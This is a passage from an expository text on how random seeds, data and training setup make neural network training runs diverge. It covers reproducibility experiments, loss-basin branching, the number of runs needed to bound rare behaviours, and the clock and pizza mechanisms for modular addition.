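Two models from one pretraining run may agree because they share a seed, which gave them the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. To test this, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed. The repeats had exactly the same starting weights and data order as the original. They differed from the original only in hardware and software, and from each other only in the small, unrepeatable errors that graphics processors make.

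After post-training, models from different runs with this one seed correlated at 0.844 on average. On the same corpus, models from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models that shared a pretraining run at 0.985. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing the run did.

The researchers also trained two partial repeats, each with the starting weights of one run and the data order of another. Pairs that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order. Pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

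The weights drifted apart in the same way. In short test runs from one seed, the weights differed by a few parts per million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the first full repeat was 86% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be, and by the end it was 94% as far.

Even the small advantage of a shared seed may be due to chance. Chang and colleagues repeated only one seed, and their error bars cover variation across prompts but not across runs. On harmless prompts, the runs that shared a seed agreed less than runs with different seeds did (0.819 against 0.851).

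On ordinary hardware, a pretraining seed therefore does not determine which model training produces. Twins share one particular set of pretrained weights, which is possible only by copying them. Running the same seed again gives another draw from the model distribution.

Pretraining does not always matter more than fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement between models on ordinary tasks than changing the pretraining seed did.

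### The smallest change that matters

Summers and Dinneen had earlier trained 100 small networks on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed, and their results make the partial repeats less surprising.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
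| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

Varying all the sources together did not produce much more variation than varying one, so their effects do not simply add up. Training amplifies any difference between runs, and the amplified difference ends up about the same size whatever started it. Fixing one source therefore barely reduces the variation while another remains.

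Summers and Dinneen followed one pair of networks that began with this smallest possible difference in a single weight. Their accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. By the end, both scored about 90%, but the typical pair of this kind disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images. In a linear model, which has no hidden layer between input and output, the same change left all the final predictions unchanged. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

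### Splitting a run in two

If training amplifies small differences, it matters when they arise. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used a branching experiment to find out when the outcome becomes fixed. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each to the end with its own random data order and image alterations. Then they compared the two finished networks and repeated the procedure for other values of k.

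Their comparison looks at what lies between the two networks. Let W₁ and W₂ be the two lists of final weights. For any fraction α between 0 and 1, the blend αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ is also a list of weights, so it defines a network whose error E can be measured. The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two ends:

barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

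If each setting of the weights is a point in a landscape, the error is the height at that point. When the barrier between two networks is close to zero, they lie in the same valley, or basin, and researchers call them linearly mode connected. A high barrier means that a ridge separates them. The barrier is informative only along a straight line, because earlier work had found curved paths of low error even between networks trained from entirely different starting weights.

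When the copies split at the start of training, the barrier was high for every network except the smallest, and blends midway between them did no better than random guessing. The barrier disappeared when they split later. Measured by test error, it was gone if they split after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies that split after that point ended up in the same basin, whatever order they saw the remaining data in.

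Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this on two networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length training schedule after the split, and the results hardly changed.

In these experiments, the two copies received different random data throughout the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single small change to the weights would be enough to separate the copies. They made two copies at step t, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data, with all other randomness removed. At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to put a small network in a different basin. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth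 the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

Some of these barriers might have come only from the order of the neurons. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, so two networks that compute the same thing could appear to lie in different basins. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to match the neurons of one copy to those of the other, and the barriers did not shrink. A better matching algorithm might still shrink them, but the networks' internal activity also differed more when the barriers were higher, which is evidence that the networks really differ. Design choices such as a wider, shallower network and a longer initial period of small steps made training more stable, but no combination the researchers tried removed the sensitivity at the start.

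The early part of training may fix a network's basin while leaving many of its answers to individual examples open until much later. This would explain why one of Summers and Dinneen's results seems to conflict with Frankle and colleagues' findings. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let them differ by chance, yet the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. By Frankle and colleagues' measure, a similar network would have settled well before then. But the two experiments measure different things, and Kwok and colleagues note that networks in the same basin can still give different answers to individual examples.

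### Two basins among the hundred BERTs

The basin a network ends up in matters only if networks in different basins behave differently. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), using the hundred BERTs that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. They took the five models that relied on the word-overlap shortcut least often and the five that relied on it most often, and blended the weights of every pair.

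Blends of two models from the same group worked well, but blends of models from different groups had a higher loss, even on examples like those in the training set. The two groups had therefore ended up in separate basins.

Juneja and colleagues sorted all the models, not just the extremes, by finding the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair and grouping models with low barriers between them. They found two clusters. Models in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Models in the larger one were sensitive to grammar but often used another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any clause it contains. That rule fails for "if the shop is open, she will buy bread", which does not imply that the shop is open. Neither cluster therefore corresponds to the correct rule.

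A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its reliance on word overlap much better than the sharpness of the valley around it did. Other researchers had linked that sharpness to how well a network generalizes. Models near the boundary between the clusters, though, behaved somewhat like those on the other side. Models fine-tuned to detect paraphrases also formed two basins, but on a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, models that behaved differently were extremely rare.

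The checkpoints described in Saphra's essay come from this project. Juneja and colleagues conclude from them that researchers may be able to predict early in fine-tuning which rule a model will end up with. The barriers appear in the loss on ordinary data, so a researcher could look for separate groups without first devising an unusual test to tell them apart.

Earlier experiments found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in one basin. Juneja and colleagues suggest this may be because image classifiers mostly combine local details such as textures, whereas grammar applies to a sentence as a whole. More pretraining does not always help keep runs in one basin. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from three stages of pretraining, and on two tasks the most heavily pretrained models were the easiest to push into different basins.

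Fine-tuning seeds mattered far more for these BERTs than post-training seeds did for Chang and colleagues' twins, and it isn't clear why. One possible reason is that the twins' post-training data had many direct examples of when to refuse, while the BERTs' training data had few examples that could distinguish the two rules.

### A map of training

Branching experiments show when runs part but not what happens to them along the way. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, tried to map the routes that different runs take. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for sequences in which an unseen state changes from time to time and affects the measurements. Their method has six steps.

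1. Train the same recipe with 40 seeds and save checkpoints throughout.
2. Summarize the weights at each checkpoint with 14 numbers, such as their average size and how much they vary. A model of the weights themselves would have far too many quantities to estimate.
3. Rescale each number to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within each run.
4. Fit the hidden Markov model to all the sequences. It assumes that a run is in one of a few states at each checkpoint, that the next state depends only on the present one, and that each state has its own typical values for the 14 numbers.
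5. Choose how many states to allow. The researchers held back a fifth of the runs and picked the number that best described them, with a penalty for extra complexity.
6. Draw each state as a point on a map, with an arrow wherever at least one run moved from one state to another.

In symbols, if s is the hidden state and z the list of rescaled numbers, the model consists of the probabilities

P(sₜ = k | sₜ₋₁ = j)

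for moving from state j to state k, and a bell-shaped distribution of z for each state:

zₜ ~ N(μₖ, Σₖ) when sₜ = k

Here μₖ gives the typical values in state k, and Σₖ describes how they vary together.

Hu and colleagues then asked whether a run's route was related to how long it took to learn. They used the fraction of checkpoints each run spent in each state in a linear regression to predict when its accuracy on new examples would first pass a threshold. They call a state a detour if some runs succeed without visiting it and more time spent in it is associated with slower learning.

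One task was modular addition, in which a small network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Networks often memorize the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones, a delayed success known as grokking. Some of the 40 runs learned to solve new examples thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. All started in the same state. Of three example runs, the fastest went directly to the state where the network solves new examples, while the slowest passed through two detour states first. The fraction of time each run spent in each state accounted for nearly all the variation in learning time (R² = 0.977).

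The routes separated soon after memorization, and the overall size of the weights was the clearest sign of which route a run was on. It fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, while on the slower routes it first fell by either less (0.59) or more (2.08).

The regression describes finished runs and doesn't predict new ones. It also doesn't establish that detours cause delays, because a slow run has to spend its extra time in some state. Stronger evidence comes from changing the training setup. Forty runs of a standard image classifier on CIFAR-100 all followed the same route. When Hu and colleagues removed two features known to make training smoother, the map split into a fast route averaging about 3,500 steps and a slow one averaging about 7,300. They made the opposite change to modular addition by adding layer normalization, which smooths training, and using smaller batches.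 The forks disappeared and the network learned about 30 times faster. How much the seed affects the course of training therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

### Fifty language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 runs of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, to test how stable pretraining is. The runs cover five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Most runs of the same size improved at the same stages and had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests throughout training.

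The seeds' individual answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On two science tests, agreement between seeds rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. One likely reason for the early peak is that language models at first rely mostly on how common each word is, which a model can learn from any seed.

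The researchers also compared each model with its own final version. Up to step 10,000, the agreement between a model's answers and its final ones was only about 0.5, and it kept rising until the end of training. After about 7% of training, the seeds were as far apart as they would ever be, but each model kept changing its answers. This is some evidence that a run can diverge from the others well before its own outcome is settled.

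Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, using the four tests on which all the models did better than chance. Only two of the 50 runs qualified, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, and they were also the only runs whose loss suddenly jumped during training. The researchers found early signs of such instability using maps based on statistics of the weights, like those of Hu and colleagues. Two failures in ten runs of the largest model are too few for a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

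### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

For some abilities, the same recipe normally succeeds in some runs and fails in others, so a failure is not a sign that training went wrong. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which describes the two clusters of runs on long addition problems, connects such clusters to a dispute about larger models. Language models sometimes seem to acquire an ability suddenly when they reach a certain size. One side believes the ability really does appear at that size, while sceptics argue that the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Both sides usually train only one model per size.

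The researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Suppose that a fraction p of runs succeed, with average accuracy a, and the rest fail, with average accuracy b. The average over all runs is

pa + (1 − p)b

In the experiments, the fraction of successful runs, their average accuracy and the overall average accuracy all rose gradually over most of the range of sizes, but the most common outcome jumped. If the fraction of successful runs rises from 45% to 55%, the overall average moves only a little, but the most common outcome changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

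There was also a real threshold at three layers. Networks with fewer layers never solved the longer problems, even when they were perfect on problems of familiar length. With three layers, some runs succeeded and the outcomes split into two groups. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so a single run per size would probably overestimate how large a network needs to be.

The same split appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights. Retraining it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and trained it further with 80 seeds. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When questions made up 5% of the text, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some still scored near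 zero while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every seed learned the format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned it reliably at 10%. All 80 models started with most of their weights from one pretraining run, so independent pretraining runs might vary more.

To test the sceptics' explanation, the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss, which changes smoothly. The models trained on the 10% mixture still formed separate groups (p < 0.001), although the distribution of their losses on the training text as a whole had a single smooth peak. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not create the split, though it can exaggerate one.

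Larger models did not always agree more with each other. In another experiment, researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a rule based only on word order. On a test that separates the two rules, a model scores 100% if it always follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it always follows the word-order rule. Models with three layers scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent, but which rule they followed depended on the seed, with most seeds scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

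## How many models must be sampled, and what can the sample prove?

If a researcher trained only one of the six-layer networks that turn statements into questions, and it scored 0%, testing it on a million more sentences would make her very sure about that network. She would still have only one run as evidence about the training recipe.

### More questions cannot replace more runs

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the uncertainty in a test score into a part that comes from the run and a part that comes from the test items. Let σ² be the variance of the true score between runs, and v the variance of the result on a single question within a run. If a researcher trains n models and gives each its own m questions, the variance of the average score is

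σ²/n + v/(nm)

More questions shrink only the second term. Suppose that true accuracy is around 80% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single answer then has a standard deviation of about 40 points, and the formula gives these standard errors:

| Runs | Questions per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.0 points |
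| 10 | 100 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

Ten training runs tested on 100 questions each give a better estimate of a training recipe's effects than one run tested on 100,000. Similarly, collecting repeated answers from a model that responds partly by chance does not replace training more models. Chang and colleagues collected 64,240 responses from each of their models, which measured each model well but still gave them only one sample from each recipe.

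Researchers usually give every run the same questions, so adding runs does not average out luck in the choice of questions. Knopov and Shvai point out that this luck cancels in a comparison if it shifts both methods equally. If the questions happen to suit one method better, the error remains, and the spread between runs does not reveal it.

### Behaviours that never appear in the sample

Sometimes the question is whether a recipe ever produces a certain behaviour. Suppose it does so in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all lack the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, we can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The largest value we cannot rule out is

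p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without the behaviour | 95% upper bound on its probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

With more than about twenty runs, the bound is close to 3/n. It holds only if the researcher would notice the behaviour in any run that had it. Testing each model more thoroughly makes this more likely, but doesn't lower the bound.

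Small samples can miss common outcomes too. In the tomato example, where 70% of runs rely on colour and 30% on shape, three runs would all rely on the same feature 37% of the time. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a real case from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The results fell into two groups, but a statistical test on five seeds did not detect this (p = 0.38). The second group became visible only with the tenth seed.

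In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) propose that publishers of fine-tuned models report bounds of this kind. Their "recipe card" would list a required score, the number of runs made, the number that fell short, and an upper bound on the probability that a new run falls short. They surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. Only three reported results from more than one run, and none reported how often runs fail.

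Choi and colleagues also ran 36 fine-tuning recipes 59 times each. If no run fails, 59 is the smallest number of runs that brings the bound on the failure rate below 5%. If one fails, it takes 93 runs in total. Van der Wal and colleagues saw two failures in ten runs of their largest model, which puts the bound at 51%.

One of the 36 recipes trained a language model to detect made-up answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell short of the required score, and several scored close to chance. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. Approving recipes by their mean or median score often let through ones with too high a failure rate. A failure rate measured on one data set may also not hold on another. One recipe never failed until the researchers adapted it to a related task, where most runs failed.

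### How many runs does it take to see a difference?

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so some splits will look uneven by chance. The experiment therefore shows that an average over five seeds can be misleading, but not how often this happens. Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs.

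*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a test with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the confidence intervals of competing methods overlapped for most of training, so the ranking was unclear. The average interval width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds helped less on most tasks. With ten seeds, the width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Using only a few seeds can also understate the variance, which makes the interval too narrow.

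A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference a researcher wants to detect. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

runs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before retraining one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They lacked the resources for either and withdrew five conclusions.

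Even the figure of 11 is very uncertain, because it relies on a σ estimated from only three runs. The 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and putting those limits into the formula gives anything from 3 to about 400 runs. Two of the three runs were near 76 and one was near 69, so this recipe may also occasionally fail, in which case the average is the wrong thing to study.

The number of runs needed also depends on what the researcher measures. In the same three runs, the typical reasoning text was always entirely in Greek, and its median length varied only from 132 to 152 words. The share of Greek had little room to vary because it was already at its maximum, but the length could have varied much more.

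Ginjala and colleagues did a similar calculation for fairness in speech recognition. For one measure of the gap between accents, they found that 94 seeds per system would be needed. They had estimated the spread from only six runs, so they warned that this figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude and means "more than anyone will train". On another measure, the requirement fell from five seeds to one when they used more training data, so a seed count from one setting may be wrong for another.

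*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate the spread. Knopov and Shvai found that using the pilot's variance estimate directly often leads to too few runs, and that using an upper confidence limit on the variance works much better.

They also studied the opposite claim, that two methods perform equally well. Failing to find a difference does not support this claim, because a small experiment would probably miss a real difference. To support it, a researcher must choose in advance a margin too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training a model to recognize unfamiliar images, with two runs of each. Their scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this did not establish that the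 methods were equal to within 0.01. Because the runs varied so much, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing that. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

### Resampling seeds and test items together

These formulas assume that results follow roughly a bell curve. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, offer a method that does not. They pretrained BERT 25 times from scratch, with different starting weights and data orders, and released all the models. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates how far an average over these models could be from the average over unlimited seeds and test items. An ordinary bootstrap imitates a repeat of the experiment by drawing a new sample from the observed results, with replacement, so that some results appear twice and others not at all. The Multi-Bootstrap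 does this for seeds and test items at once:

1. Draw 25 seeds with replacement from the 25 pretraining seeds.
2. Draw a test set of the original size, with replacement, from the test items.
3. Compute the average score of the drawn models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty from both sources.

If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the researcher averages over those runs first, because they are not independent samples of the pretraining run.

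Sellam and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Like D'Amour and colleagues, they correlated each model's gender associations with employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. After they trained every model further on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped, the correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4.

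The two ranges overlap, but each treated model has an untreated partner with the same pretraining. In a paired design like this, the variance of the difference between the averages a and b is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

If a model that is unusually biased before treatment tends to remain so afterwards, the covariance is positive and the estimated difference is less uncertain. The Multi-Bootstrap uses this by drawing the same seeds for both versions. The mean correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

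The researchers also pretrained 25 new models entirely on the altered text. These had no partners, so they had to draw the seeds separately for each group. The new models had a mean correlation of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models treated afterwards, and p was 0.132 when both the seeds and the 60 occupations in the test were resampled. Ignoring either source of chance would have made the evidence look much stronger, with p = 0.005 if only the seeds were resampled and 0.053 if only the occupations were.

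Pairing works when two models share a pretrained checkpoint. Sharing a seed number is not enough, because repeating a seed does not reproduce the run.

A bootstrap also cannot produce an outcome missing from the sample. If none of the 25 models has a behaviour, no resampled population has it either, and the bootstrap interval is zero to zero. The correct upper bound is the 11% from the earlier table.

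### Testing an algorithm on limited data

So far, the training data have been fixed. A general claim about an algorithm must also hold for other training sets from the same source, and Luo and Barber prove a limit on what any experiment can establish about such claims.

Suppose a researcher has N examples and wants to certify that an algorithm trained on n examples has risk below a threshold τ. She may run the algorithm as often as she likes, on any real or invented data and with any seeds, but may not read its code. If the risk is τ or more, her test must have probability at most α of certifying the algorithm, whatever the algorithm and the data source.

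Let R be the algorithm's true risk and R_max the risk of the worst possible model. For losses with an upper limit and large N, the chance that the test certifies a good algorithm, known as its power, is at most about

α × [(R_max − R)/(R_max − τ)]^(N/n)

For a perfect algorithm, a threshold of 50% error and α = 5%, the power is at most 10% if N equals n, 20% if N is twice n, and 80% if N is four times n. A more realistic goal, certifying that an algorithm with 5% error has less than 10%, would require about 51 times n examples for 80% power. If the loss has no upper limit, the power never exceeds α, however much data is available.

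The proof constructs a bad algorithm that the test will probably mistake for the good one.

1. Take a good algorithm A. There are infinitely many possible examples, but the test can use only finitely many, so some example has almost no chance of appearing in it. Call this example the poison.
2. Define an algorithm A′ that behaves exactly like A unless its training set contains the poison. If it does, A′ returns the worst possible model.
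3. Alter the data source so that a small fraction c of examples are the poison. Make c just large enough for the risk of A′ to reach τ.
4. The researcher's N examples all lack the poison with probability (1 − c)ᴺ. Her test then gives the same results for A′ as for A.
5. The test may certify A′ with probability at most α. Its power for A, multiplied by (1 − c)ᴺ, therefore cannot exceed α.

For a perfect algorithm and a threshold of 50%, the poison must be in half of all training sets, so (1 − c)ⁿ = 1/2. Then (1 − c)ᴺ = (1/2)^(N/n), and the power is at most α × 2^(N/n).

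A simple test comes close to this limit when the loss records only whether an answer is right or wrong. The researcher divides her data into separate batches of n + 1 examples. For each batch, she trains a model on n examples and tests it on the remaining one, then she counts the errors across batches. Each batch gives one independent result, much as each run did in the bound on rare behaviours. Cleverer ways of reusing the data can add almost nothing to the guarantee.

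Assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning that deleting one training example hardly changes the loss on average, excludes A′ only if the allowed change is smaller than order 1/n. Deleting an example from the training data of A′ makes a large difference only if that example is the poison, which has a probability of about 1/n, so the average change is also of order 1/n. If the assumption is much stricter than that, testing one fitted model is enough, as explained earlier. Luo and Barber find no useful level of strictness in between. The same limit applies to comparing two algorithms, because Luo and Barber can treat the pair as a single algorithm whose loss is the difference between the two losses.

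Nobody expects a standard training program to contain such a trap. The theorem implies only that confidence in estimates of algorithm risk must rest on some assumption about the algorithm or the data, not that the estimates are usually wrong. Luo and Barber leave open whether a mild and believable assumption would be enough.

### Seeds are unlimited, but data are not

The theorem does not restrict claims about a recipe. With the training set fixed, the researcher can draw as many fresh seeds as her compute allows, and each gives an independent model. If 1% of seeds lead to a bad model, she can keep training new models until she finds one. She cannot search for rare training sets this way, because she has only N examples.

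Ordinary statistics therefore apply to models sampled from a training recipe. If 299 runs on one data set all lack a behaviour, its probability under that recipe is below 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the behaviour depends on the data and not on the seed, the 299 runs count as only one sample from the possible data sets. At the same confidence level, the upper bound on the behaviour's probability is then 95%.

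In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the training seed mattered little. The researchers trained agents on three separate batches of data, with eight seeds per batch, and repeated this in three settings. The seed never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The rest came from the choice of batch and from variation that neither factor explained. Three batches are few, but a population that varied only the seed would have missed an important source of variation. In this case the researchers could generate more batches, because the data were recordings of a model's own attempts at tasks.

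Researchers with limited data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. They then use the average error to estimate how well a model trained on all the data will do. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression this average estimates algorithm risk (the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same source) better than model risk (the error of the one model trained on all the data).

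This is because the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed answers and the fitted line. In the standard model with bell-shaped noise, the residuals are statistically independent of the fitted coefficients, which determine the model's true error. Suppose two data sets have the same inputs but different random noise in the answers, and a model is fitted to the first. Cross-validation on either data set is then equally informative about that model's true error.

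Cross-validation therefore suits a researcher who wants to study algorithms, but its usual error bars are too narrow. With ten parts, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, and every example is used for both training and testing, so the measured errors are not independent. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bates and colleagues propose a nested version of cross-validation that estimates the uncertainty better, though it cannot provide the assumption-free guarantee that Luo and Barber rule out.

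### Populations that misrepresent their recipe

All these calculations assume that the models in a population are fair draws from the distribution under study. Discarding failed runs violates this assumption. In the survey by Choi and colleagues, two publishers said their model was the best of three seeds, and a third had discarded a run that did no better than guessing. If one run in five fails, the best of three fails only 0.8% of the time, but someone who runs the recipe once has a 20% chance of failure. Henderson and colleagues criticized this practice in reinforcement learning, where some papers reported only the top few runs. Choosing the best of three is legitimate if the stated procedure includes that selection, but then each group of three runs counts as one draw.

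Tuning on one seed causes a similar bias. Suppose a developer tries ten settings once each and keeps the one with the highest score. If all ten are equally good and scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above its own long-run mean. With the 4.4-point spread of the Greek models, that is nearly 7 points. Using the same seed for all ten does not remove the bias, because training amplifies the small differences between settings. The developer can avoid it by choosing the settings first, then training the population with new seeds and leaving out the winning run. In Choi and colleagues' random sample of model documentation, 56% listed a fixed seed, and 84% of those used 42, usually the software's default.

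Post-training one pretrained model many times takes the least compute of any way to build a large population of language models. But the differences among these models don't include the variation between pretraining runs. If 299 such models all lack a behaviour, the behaviour is rare among post-trained versions of that checkpoint, but the sample still covers only one pretraining run.

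## Do models from the same recipe work the same way inside?

Two networks that answer every question identically may still compute their answers in different ways. To find out whether a recipe always produces the same mechanism, a researcher has to examine the internals of many networks trained with it. This is practical only when the networks are small and the researcher understands the task well enough to recognize a correct method.

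Researchers usually study this question with modular addition, the task on which Hu and colleagues mapped the training paths of 40 runs. The network must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 gives 1. There are only p² possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

### Adding on a clock face

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that it had learned to add much as we add hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hours start again after twelve.

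The network places the numbers around a circle. For p = 7, neighbouring numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. In symbols, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2π/p. To add a and b, the network must add their angles, but it has only the coordinates of the two points. Two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

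sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 3 + 5, the steps are:

1. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97).
2. The identities give 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 for the first coordinate and −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78 for the second.
3. The point (0.62, 0.78) lies at 51.4 degrees, which is the position of the number 1.

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c). The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours on the circle, 0 and 2, score 0.62, and the other numbers score below zero.

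When p is larger, the right answer's neighbours score almost as high as it does. For p = 59, the runner-up scores 0.994 and the right answer scores 1. Networks widen this gap by using several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, the angle between consecutive numbers is k times as large (w = 2πk/p), so numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another. If we add up the scores for frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores less than 2.

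### Adding on a pizza

The clock has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. In a transformer, the part called attention can supply these products. It lets one position in the input take in information from another, scaled by a number that also depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed all these numbers at the same value, so the network could only add the two points together before passing the result to its ordinary layers. The network still learned modular addition perfectly, but by a different method.

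This method works with the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. Four pairs of numbers give a remainder of 1 when p is 7:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Direction, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 25.7° | 0.90 | 51.4° |
| 2 and 6 | 25.7° | 0.22 | 51.4° |
| 3 and 5 | 205.7° | 0.62 | 51.4° |
| 4 and 4 | 205.7° | 1.00 | 51.4° (after a full turn) |

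All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, two on each side. Doubling the angle of any of them gives 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to identify the midpoint's line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

A network can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and ordinary layers can easily compute absolute values. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing a layer's output for every possible input. The later paper explains that the layer doubles the angle by using its many neurons together to approximate an integral, much as thin strips approximate the area under a curve.

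The pizza's score for answer c is

|cos w(a − b)/2| · cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor is the method's weakness. The midpoint of 2 and 6 is so close to the centre that all the scores shrink to less than a quarter of their size, and a little noise could change which answer scores highest. On a real clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre and the method cannot distinguish the two pairs. Extra circles help here too, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

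### Which settings lead to which method

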